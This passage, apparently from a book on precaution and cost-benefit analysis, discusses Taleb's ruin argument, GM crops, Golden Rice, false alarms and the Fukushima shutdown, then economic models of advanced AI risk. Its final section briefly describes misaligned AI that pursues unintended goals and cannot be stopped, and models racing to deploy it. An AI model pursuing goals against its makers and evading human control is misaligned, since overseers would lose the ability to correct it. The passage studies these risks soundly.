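The argument relies heavily on repetition, because anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin as a one-off has the same reason to accept the next one. Suppose an activity carries a 0.1% chance of ruin each time. The chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is about 63%. After 5,000 rounds it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one-in-10,000 risk, which takes ten times as many rounds to reach the same chance of ruin.

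Suppose ordinary life is worth 1 per round and the risky activity raises this to 2. Someone who takes the 0.1% risk every round can expect about 999 rounds before ruin, worth 1,998 in total, however long the future might have been. Someone who always refuses gets 1 per round indefinitely. Over 1,000 rounds, the risk-taker's expected total is 1,263, compared with 1,000 for the cautious person. The totals are equal at about 1,600 rounds, after which the cautious person's lead keeps growing. If the activity made each round worth 11, the totals would be equal at about 11,000 rounds. A larger benefit only delays the point at which caution is better, so no finite benefit per round justifies repeating the risk indefinitely.

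Taking the risk once can still be worthwhile. It adds about 1 and sacrifices 0.1% of the remaining future, so the gain exceeds the loss if fewer than about 1,000 rounds remain. An ordinary expected-value calculation gives this answer if it includes the future that ruin would destroy. The repetition argument therefore shows that cost-benefit analysts must count that future, but not that they should stop calculating. Taleb and his colleagues need to assume an infinite loss to reach that stronger conclusion.

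The 63% figure also depends on the risk staying the same. If people learned enough to halve the risk every round, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2%. But surviving many rounds is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, just as twenty years without a catastrophe were weak evidence that the hypothetical technology was safe.

### Can a crop cause ruin?

Critics of the argument accept that genes spread but ask how they would destroy anything on a global scale. Most crops compete poorly with other plants unless farmers water and weed them. The National Academies found that genes from GM crops had moved into wild relatives, but found no case in which this had harmed the environment. The nearest thing to an uncontrolled escape is creeping bentgrass, a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller. It spread from fields in Oregon and Idaho in the 2000s and still grows along irrigation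 ditches there, where it is a nuisance, perhaps a permanent one, but not a global catastrophe.

The same review found no evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than other foods. Its committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern linking GM foods to cancer, obesity, diabetes or several other conditions. This is a better comparison than Robert Kehoe's studies of lead, in which both groups were breathing lead, but it would miss a small effect or one that takes fifty years to appear. Such an effect would be a latent harm, like that of leaded petrol, and could be very serious without amounting to ruin.

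Farmers can also withdraw a crop, at least in some cases. In 2000 an American campaign group found StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Its maker stopped selling the seed, and the maize almost disappeared from the food supply within a few years.

Taleb and colleagues would answer that these arguments all rely on a lack of evidence, and that evidence of ruin comes too late. They believe analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic from how a system is connected, without knowing what would go wrong. This is the weakest step in their case. Something can spread widely without causing ruin, as dandelions have over most of the world, so a system's connections show how far a harm could travel but not how severe it would be.

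The argument also requires some judgement about probability. "The Precautionary Principle" accepts this when it says that certain risks are "practically of probability zero", since the Earth has survived countless natural variations. Without this exception, the infinite loss would forbid everything, which is the problem of fanaticism again. With it, the dispute is about whether the chance of ruin from a GM crop is practically zero too. The alleged omission from the cost-benefit analysis is therefore an unknown mechanism, rather than a tail risk whose probability could be multiplied by its loss.

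### Would the argument forbid ordinary breeding?

People have been changing crops for thousands of years, and Taleb's critics ask why the precautionary principle would not have stopped them. He answers that traditional breeders work from the bottom up. When a bad variety fails on someone's farm, the neighbours notice and it does not spread. In his view, an engineer who moves a gene from a fish into a tomato has no such history of local trials to rely on.

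This describes village farming better than modern plant breeding. In the 1960s American seed companies produced most of their hybrid maize from one line of plants, which had a trait that made it unnecessary to remove the male flowers by hand. By 1970 more than three-quarters of the country's maize had the trait, which also made it vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The fungus destroyed about 15% of the national crop in one season. The maize was not genetically engineered, but this was the kind of connected failure that Taleb and his colleagues fear. Their own example, the Irish potato famine, also comes from conventional farming.

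Since the 1930s, breeders have also exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and selected useful mutants, releasing more than 3,000 varieties. The method alters many genes at random, and most governments require no special safety assessment for the new varieties. If speed and lack of evolutionary testing are the problem, these varieties are at least as suspect as a plant with one well-understood genetic change.

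The argument therefore gives a better reason to worry about planting one uniform crop everywhere than about genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues partly accept this, calling monoculture a concern in itself but saying that engineering makes it worse. Whether engineering does so depends on the crop. Seed companies usually breed the same engineered trait into many local varieties, so two fields of GM maize may share an inserted gene but differ in many other ways.

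### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice is the standard example of the harm caution can do. Swiss and German scientists announced in 2000 that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinded 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that half of them died within a year of losing their sight. Many of these children lived in places where rice was the main food.

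In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had deprived India of about 1.4 million years of life over roughly a decade. Opponents did not cause all of the delay. The first version of the rice contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was still not ready for farmers, because its yields in Philippine trials were disappointing. Indian breeders later found that one version of the inserted genes had disrupted a gene for normal growth and stunted their plants. Regulation made these problems slower to discover and fix, but nobody can say precisely how much of the loss it caused.

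The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals cited a lack of scientific agreement and revoked the permit until the government could show that the rice was safe.

Taleb and colleagues compare promoting GM crops as a remedy for hunger to urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They point out that other remedies exist, such as vitamin supplements, and that the United States was using more than 40% of its maize for fuel, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. These alternatives reduce the added benefit of Golden Rice. However, supplements help only the children who receive them, and cancelling a GM crop would not redirect American maize to India.

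The case for delay depends heavily on the chance of ruin. If the estimate is right, each year of delay took away 140,000 years of life. The 8 billion people alive today have perhaps 320 billion years of life left. Even ignoring future generations, delay would therefore save more years of life than it took away if growing the rice carried a yearly risk of human extinction above about one in 2.3 million. At a risk of one in 10,000, it would save more than 200 times as many years as it took away. Nobody has described how two genes for beta-carotene could create a risk of either size. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has a reason to wait, but would need to explain why the same chance does not apply to every new variety of rice.

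### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has several versions, and its supporters and critics often argue about different ones. The best-known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it rules out using "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental damage.

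This weak version removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not require any particular action, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for comparing costs. The makers of leaded petrol insisted on proof of harm before anyone restricted their product, which suggests that the principle is worth stating, though critics sometimes dismiss it as too obvious.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 said that an activity "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand its possible harm. Taleb and colleagues defend a version that is also strong, because it demands near-certainty of safety, but they apply it only to risks of worldwide ruin.

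Cass Sunstein, who later proposed a margin of safety against catastrophe, made the main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* in 2003. He argued that there are risks on every side, so a strong principle forbids action, inaction and everything in between. It would forbid planting a GM crop that might harm people, and also forbid banning the crop if the ban might leave people hungry. Sunstein thought people miss this contradiction because they look at only some of the risks. They give more weight to new dangers than to familiar ones, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

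Taleb and his colleagues reply that Sunstein confuses local harm with global ruin. This answers his everyday examples, because a principle that covers only ruin doesn't apply to most of them. But his objection still holds if there is some chance of ruin on both sides. Banning the crops could carry such a chance, since higher yields reduce the pressure to clear forests and hunger can contribute to war. If even a minute chance of ruin counts as an infinite loss, then planting and banning the crops both have an infinite expected loss, and we can't choose between them by comparing the two. Taleb and his colleagues prefer removing hazards to adding new interventions, which could settle the choice, but that preference does not follow from the mathematics.

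### Three attempts at a repair

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it in every decision would be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking the offer means flying, and because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would stay in New York.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner kept maximin but limited it to cases that meet conditions he took from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The case of the traveller to Chicago does not meet these conditions, because the odds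 of a crash are well known and the better job matters a great deal.

Whether Gardiner's rule supports using maximin for GM crops depends on who is deciding. A well-fed European may care little about slightly cheaper maize, but a farmer whose aubergines are infested with caterpillars cares a lot about a 51% larger harvest. Maximin does not apply for the farmer, because the rule requires that people care little about the potential gains. It may not apply for the European either, since critics deny that ecological ruin from a crop is realistic. The requirement that ruin be realistic is also hard to apply, because it means judging that ruin is not too unlikely, and people who have no idea of the probabilities cannot easily do that.

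Sunstein proposed his own revision, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Regulators would first give unlikely disasters their full expected value, including the panic and economic damage that would follow, and then consider adding a margin of safety. He considers maximin only if regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, and even then he asks what it would cost and whether it would create new dangers. This approach stays close to cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who followed it would probably approve most GM crops and spend some money on seed banks and on keeping crops varied.

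In his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel responds to Sunstein's charge that the principle contradicts itself. He argues that any version of the principle has to state how much evidence of harm it requires, how serious the harm must be and what to do about it. His proportionality test has two parts. Consistency requires that a version that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires regulators to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

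Steel's test does not settle how much evidence of harm to demand, but it requires the same standard for planting a crop as for blocking it. If the standard is a plausible scientific mechanism that would cause many deaths, blocking Golden Rice fails the test, because vitamin A deficiency kills children by a well-known mechanism and the ruin scenario has no plausible one. If a merely conceivable mechanism is enough, blocking the rice still fails, because planting it and blocking it might both conceivably cause a disaster. Regulators could still require tests of the rice that cause little delay.

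### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's first collection of case histories consisted mostly of ignored warnings, such as those about asbestos. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then looked for such cases and gathered 88 that other writers had called false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, presents the results in the agency's second collection.

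A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution traded one risk for another | 6 |
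| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. A second was food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to approve. The third was a government decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize in case the leaf blight was as bad as the year before, but it was not.

The fourth case did the most harm. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of a new swine flu, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Although the epidemic never came, Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible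 on the evidence of the time, though officials paid too little attention to a suggestion to make and store the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner's figures do not establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The 88 cases came mainly from a handful of books and reports by critics of regulation, so they are a sample of complaints. Working out how often precaution is mistaken would require a fair sample of all decisions to take precautions. Collections of famous disasters have the same fault, since editors choose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right.

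In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected to the sorting. He argued that the study counted risks as real without demonstrated harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The largest group is the unsettled cases, which include GM crops. A case can't easily leave this group, because proving that something is harmless takes so much evidence. If only real risks and false alarms are counted, four of the 32 cases, or one in eight, were false alarms. The definition of a false alarm also excludes alarms that led to no regulation, even if they caused harm. In Britain, fewer parents had their children vaccinated against measles after a report mistakenly linked the vaccine to autism,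 but that case counts only as an unregulated alarm.

Such counts also don't measure how much harm each mistake does. Missing one danger as serious as asbestos does more harm than a great many false alarms like the warning labels on saccharin. This is the best reason for accepting more false alarms than missed dangers, but the harm from false alarms should still be counted.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

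The aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 shows how a precaution can cause deaths that go unnoticed. All of Japan's reactors stopped operating over the following months, and power companies burned more imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compares regions where prices rose by different amounts. It finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

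The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. For comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The evacuation was itself a precaution against radiation, so most of the deaths in that comparison also resulted from precaution.

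Comparing the shutdown with a past accident is slightly unfair to the people who ordered it, since they were trying to prevent the next one. On these figures, the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year. To save lives overall, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every fourteen months. Nothing in the history of nuclear power suggests that such accidents are that frequent.

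But a much worse accident was possible. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, including Tokyo. A full calculation would include that risk on one side and the deaths from air pollution on the other. Japan could also have inspected the reactors one by one and restarted the safest first, which would have removed much of the danger with fewer deaths. Taleb's own rule does not support a complete shutdown either, because under that rule a limited number of reactors is a local risk.

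### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has regulated GM crops more strictly than the United States, but it has adopted more lenient rules for some newer techniques. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made with new gene-editing methods fell under the 2001 GM law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, which became law in June 2026 and entered into force on 16 July. They will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the old rules cover gene-edited plants.

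The new regulation covers targeted mutagenesis, which edits a plant's existing genes, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants it could breed with. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the law sorts these plants into two categories:

- **Category 1** is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They escape most of the GM law, but a public database will list them and seed bags must carry a label. A plant cannot qualify if the changes make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.
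- **Category 2** is for plants with more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, food from them needs a label, and member states may ban their cultivation.

Organic farmers are not allowed to use either kind, though unavoidable traces of category 1 plants will not break the organic rules. Authorities can also take emergency measures against a category 1 plant that is likely to pose a serious risk. Golden Rice contains genes from maize and a bacterium, so it stays under the older GM law.

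For category 1, the European Union has accepted the critics' point that a change breeders could have made anyway is no more dangerous when made by gene editing. It has still excluded herbicide tolerance and insect resistance from this category, the traits responsible for most of the gains that Klümper and Qaim measured. Neither category limits how much of Europe's farmland a single variety may cover, although uniform planting let the blight of 1970 spread through American maize.

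## Advanced AI: models that trade growth and longer life against extinction

Economists who study advanced AI have included its worst outcome, human extinction, in their calculations from the start, whereas the analyses in most of the earlier cases omitted the worst outcome. The fear is that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals their makers never intended, a failure called misalignment, and that nobody could stop them. The same systems might also speed up economic growth and medicine enormously. Depending on the assumptions, the calculations support anything from stopping at once to accepting a very high risk of extinction.

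### A rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can switch on an advanced AI and choose how long to run it. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person has grown from 1 to c = e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

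Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society wants to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c). Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c), because there is a chance δ of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

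The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans, who value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The AI should therefore run until this value has risen from 6 to g/δ.

Jones set growth at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so society should never switch the AI on. The risk above which it should stay off is about 1.7% a year. Jones acknowledged that his two risk figures were "completely made up".

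How long the AI runs at a 1% risk depends on the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With a coefficient of 1 (log utility), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption, c, has grown 55-fold. With a coefficient of 2, that value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
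|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Even with log utility, taking a one-in-three risk of extinction is only slightly better than doing nothing. Life today has a value of 6. The gamble offers a two-thirds chance of a life worth 10, which gives an expected value of 6.7, an improvement of 12%.

The risk a person would accept under this rule also depends on how rich they are. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would switch on the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would refuse any yearly risk above about 0.8%.

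### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

With a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c in the model's basic units. That value is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. A society with no other source of growth should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

In a second model, Jones assumes that society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the benefit anyway, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 14% to 7%, even if AI makes consumption infinite. If AI instead raises growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

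With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or less, the value of consumption has no upper limit, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He found this unappealing. Strong risk aversion limits the gains here because death has a fixed value of zero, whereas in Weitzman's dismal theorem it made the losses grow without limit.

### Why longer lives reverse the caution

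Advanced AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing. Jones assumed that 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and considered what would happen if AI halved that rate. With a coefficient of 2, a death rate m, growth g and a discount rate of 1%, the value of the future is proportional to

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

The first term is the value of being alive with unlimited consumption, and the second subtracts what people lose because their consumption is limited. Society should adopt AI if the chance of survival times the value of the future with AI exceeds the value of the future without it.

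| | Yearly death rate | Growth | Value of the future | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2% | 325 | – |
| AI brings growth | 1% | 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption | 1% | Infinite | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings growth and longer lives | 0.5% | 10% | 458 | 29% |

In this model, extra consumption has diminishing value, but longer life does not. An added year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction, so the two trade off directly. Raising the coefficient to 3 hardly changes the acceptable risk, which becomes 26.5%.

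The increase in the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% depends on AI being the only way to reduce the death rate. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate just as quickly, the value of the future without AI is 438 and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 4%. A realistic figure would be in between, depending on how much sooner AI brought the cures.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With almost no discounting, a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 3% if AI does not lengthen lives and 91% if it does. Much of the 91% comes from population size. If people live twice as long and the number of births stays the same, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare counts that as twice the good.

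This planner also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as being as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones noted that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower all the acceptable risks. His model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, surprised some of his readers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In it, he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because the people taking the risk will already die of something else, as about 170,000 people do every day.

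His first calculation assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is about 97%. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

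### How long to wait for safer AI

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later. Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 2.5% for a life expectancy of 40 years, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 0.07%. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

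(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk of extinction by 5% a year, the formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to 32%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would otherwise have gone on to live very long lives, so waiting would do slightly more harm than good.

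| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk is 50% now | Wait if risk is 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 5 years |

The formula gives long waits only when the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly. A short wait is enough if research progresses quickly. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces a 50% risk too little to be worthwhile.

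The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The model assumes a constant death rate, whereas most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the risk at which launching is best from 32% to about 12%, if research cuts the risk by 5% a year. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best launch point is probably between 12% and 32%.

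Other assumptions also change the timing. The next table starts with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, uses the model's original death rate, and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Add discounting at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Add that life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Add that extra years of life lose value | About 9 years | 31% |

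Discounting strengthens the case for waiting, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and count for little. If life is better after launch, there is more reason to hurry, since people spend each year of delay living the worse life.

For the last row, Bostrom uses a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26, based on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. The value of x good years is then proportional to x^0.74. This implies only mild caution, since a person with this coefficient would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for the chance to double their remaining years. Bostrom remarks that few people would take such a bet at 50%.

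This coefficient does not contradict the 2 or 3 in Jones. Those higher numbers describe how quickly people come to value extra consumption less, and 0.26 describes the same decline for extra years of life. Someone may have little use for a second house and still very much want another fifty years. A coefficient of 2 for years of life in Bostrom's formula would make an immediate death infinitely bad, so even a tiny risk of one would rule out launching at once.

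### A pause just before deployment

Safety research may go much faster once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until someone can build the system and a deliberate pause before its release. In his scenarios, safety progress is very fast for the first weeks or months of the pause and fairly fast for about another year. It then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

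If six months of work on a finished system would halve a 20% risk of extinction, the pause is clearly worthwhile. The risk would fall by ten percentage points, while about 1.25% of people would die in those six months at the model's death rate, or 0.4% at the real one. Six months of delay several years earlier, when researchers had only weaker systems to study, might reduce the risk by only one percentage point. The resulting strategy is to develop the system quickly and pause once it is finished, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

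In another version, nobody knows how risky the finished system is. It could be anywhere from 1% to 99% likely to kill everyone, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test one time in five, so these tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. The option value that made waiting worthwhile in the CFC example applies here too, but only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

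A medical breakthrough that did not require superintelligence would justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. If near-finished AI systems made wars or engineered diseases more likely, the best pause would be shorter.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move the work somewhere more secretive. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but he puts current leads at only a few months. For such reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

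### What a count of life-years leaves out

These timing models count only people alive today. Kent's crude estimate in the collider debate was 10¹⁷ future lives of a hundred years each. If everyone alive today gained 1,360 years, the total would be about 10¹³ years of life, compared with 10¹⁹ for those future people. An extra extinction risk of about one in a million would then cancel the gain, unless superintelligence also protected future people from other disasters, as Bostrom thinks it might.

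He left future generations for later work. In online discussions of the paper, he said he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complicated morality. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

The calculation also ignores how deaths are distributed. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die. The first calculation would then favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, because this raises the average from 40 years to 42. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied online that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes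 even if everyone had the same chance.

He also said that he was not presenting a 97% risk as acceptable. The figure shows only that launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and the later models include some of what the first one ignores. This is fair, but in the later models launching can still be the better choice at risks of around 30%, so much of the objection applies to them too.

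People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the formula someone with ten years left should launch now and someone with sixty years left should wait about fifteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the wait, because sick and poor people have less to lose and often less time. His argument assumes that they would receive the treatments. If only a tenth of the survivors received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%, even though nine-tenths of people would be risking their lives for no extra years.

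In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people want things other than more years for themselves, such as a future for humanity after they die. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject the question and would not accept even 1%. He also criticizes the paper for leaving out consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

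Häggström rejects the defence that the models do not support a policy, because he holds researchers responsible for which calculations they publish first. He worries that AI executives will use this calculation to justify hurrying. Bostrom's defence of examining one moral view at a time is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but it would be a poor one for a government or company that adopted the conclusion without considering the other views.

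Bostrom and Jones also treat death as the worst outcome. If misaligned AI, or people who controlled a powerful AI, could make survivors' lives worse than death, the acceptable risks would be lower.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Society can usually adopt a technology gradually and learn about its dangers along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can adopt a new technology at different times. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

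This can happen in the two-period example from the CFC debate if the possible loss is 20 instead of 45. Using the technology now is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, while waiting to learn whether it is safe is still worth 4, so starting now is better.

Now suppose the technology becomes twice as productive in the second period, and the possible damage doubles too. Using it now is worth 5 + 10 − 8 = 7, but waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better because faster growth has made the first period's gain small compared with what is at stake later. If the damage had stayed at 20, using the technology now would have been worth 11, which is more than the 8 from waiting.

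In Jones's model, by contrast, faster growth always raises the highest yearly extinction risk at which society should switch the AI on. The model includes no learning, so society gains nothing by waiting. Jones notes, in summarizing Acemoglu and Lensman, that delay makes sense when the damage is partly irreversible. Extinction is completely irreversible, but waiting helps only if people can discover the danger without causing it.

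### Racing towards a shared disaster

In all these models, a single decision-maker weighs the benefits against the risk for everyone. Competing companies and governments face different incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

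The first player to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and that player wins a prize V, while the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and both suffer damage D. The expected payoffs are therefore:

- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)D

The term for the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I/π, however large the disaster would be. The table shows how large the prize must be to justify deployment by three standards when I is 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

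| Damage to each player | To beat a rival | To make an expected profit | To benefit the two players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.5 | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

If the damage is 200 and the prize is 50, each player expects a loss from deploying but would still rather deploy than let the other do it first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse. Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a stronger reason to race. If a player thinks its AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first reduces its expected damage by 20. That exceeds the cost of 10, so it would deploy even without a prize.

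The result depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If both were confident that the other would hold back, holding back would avoid the disaster, and its size would again matter to their choice. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if players choose it before the race begins and the expected damage exceeds the advantage of being first. Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can monitor each other. Tan argues that monitoring helps while both are far from finishing, but could set off a final sprint when one learns that the other is close.

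He considers two changes to the payoffs. One is that a regulator could make developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice the damage to each player to align the players' choice with their joint interest, and he admits that nobody could pay this if the damage were global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the example with damage of 200, promising the second player about 44% of the prize would remove the suicide region, but this only helps if the losing side believes that a winner with overwhelming power would keep the promise.

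### Where the probability would come from

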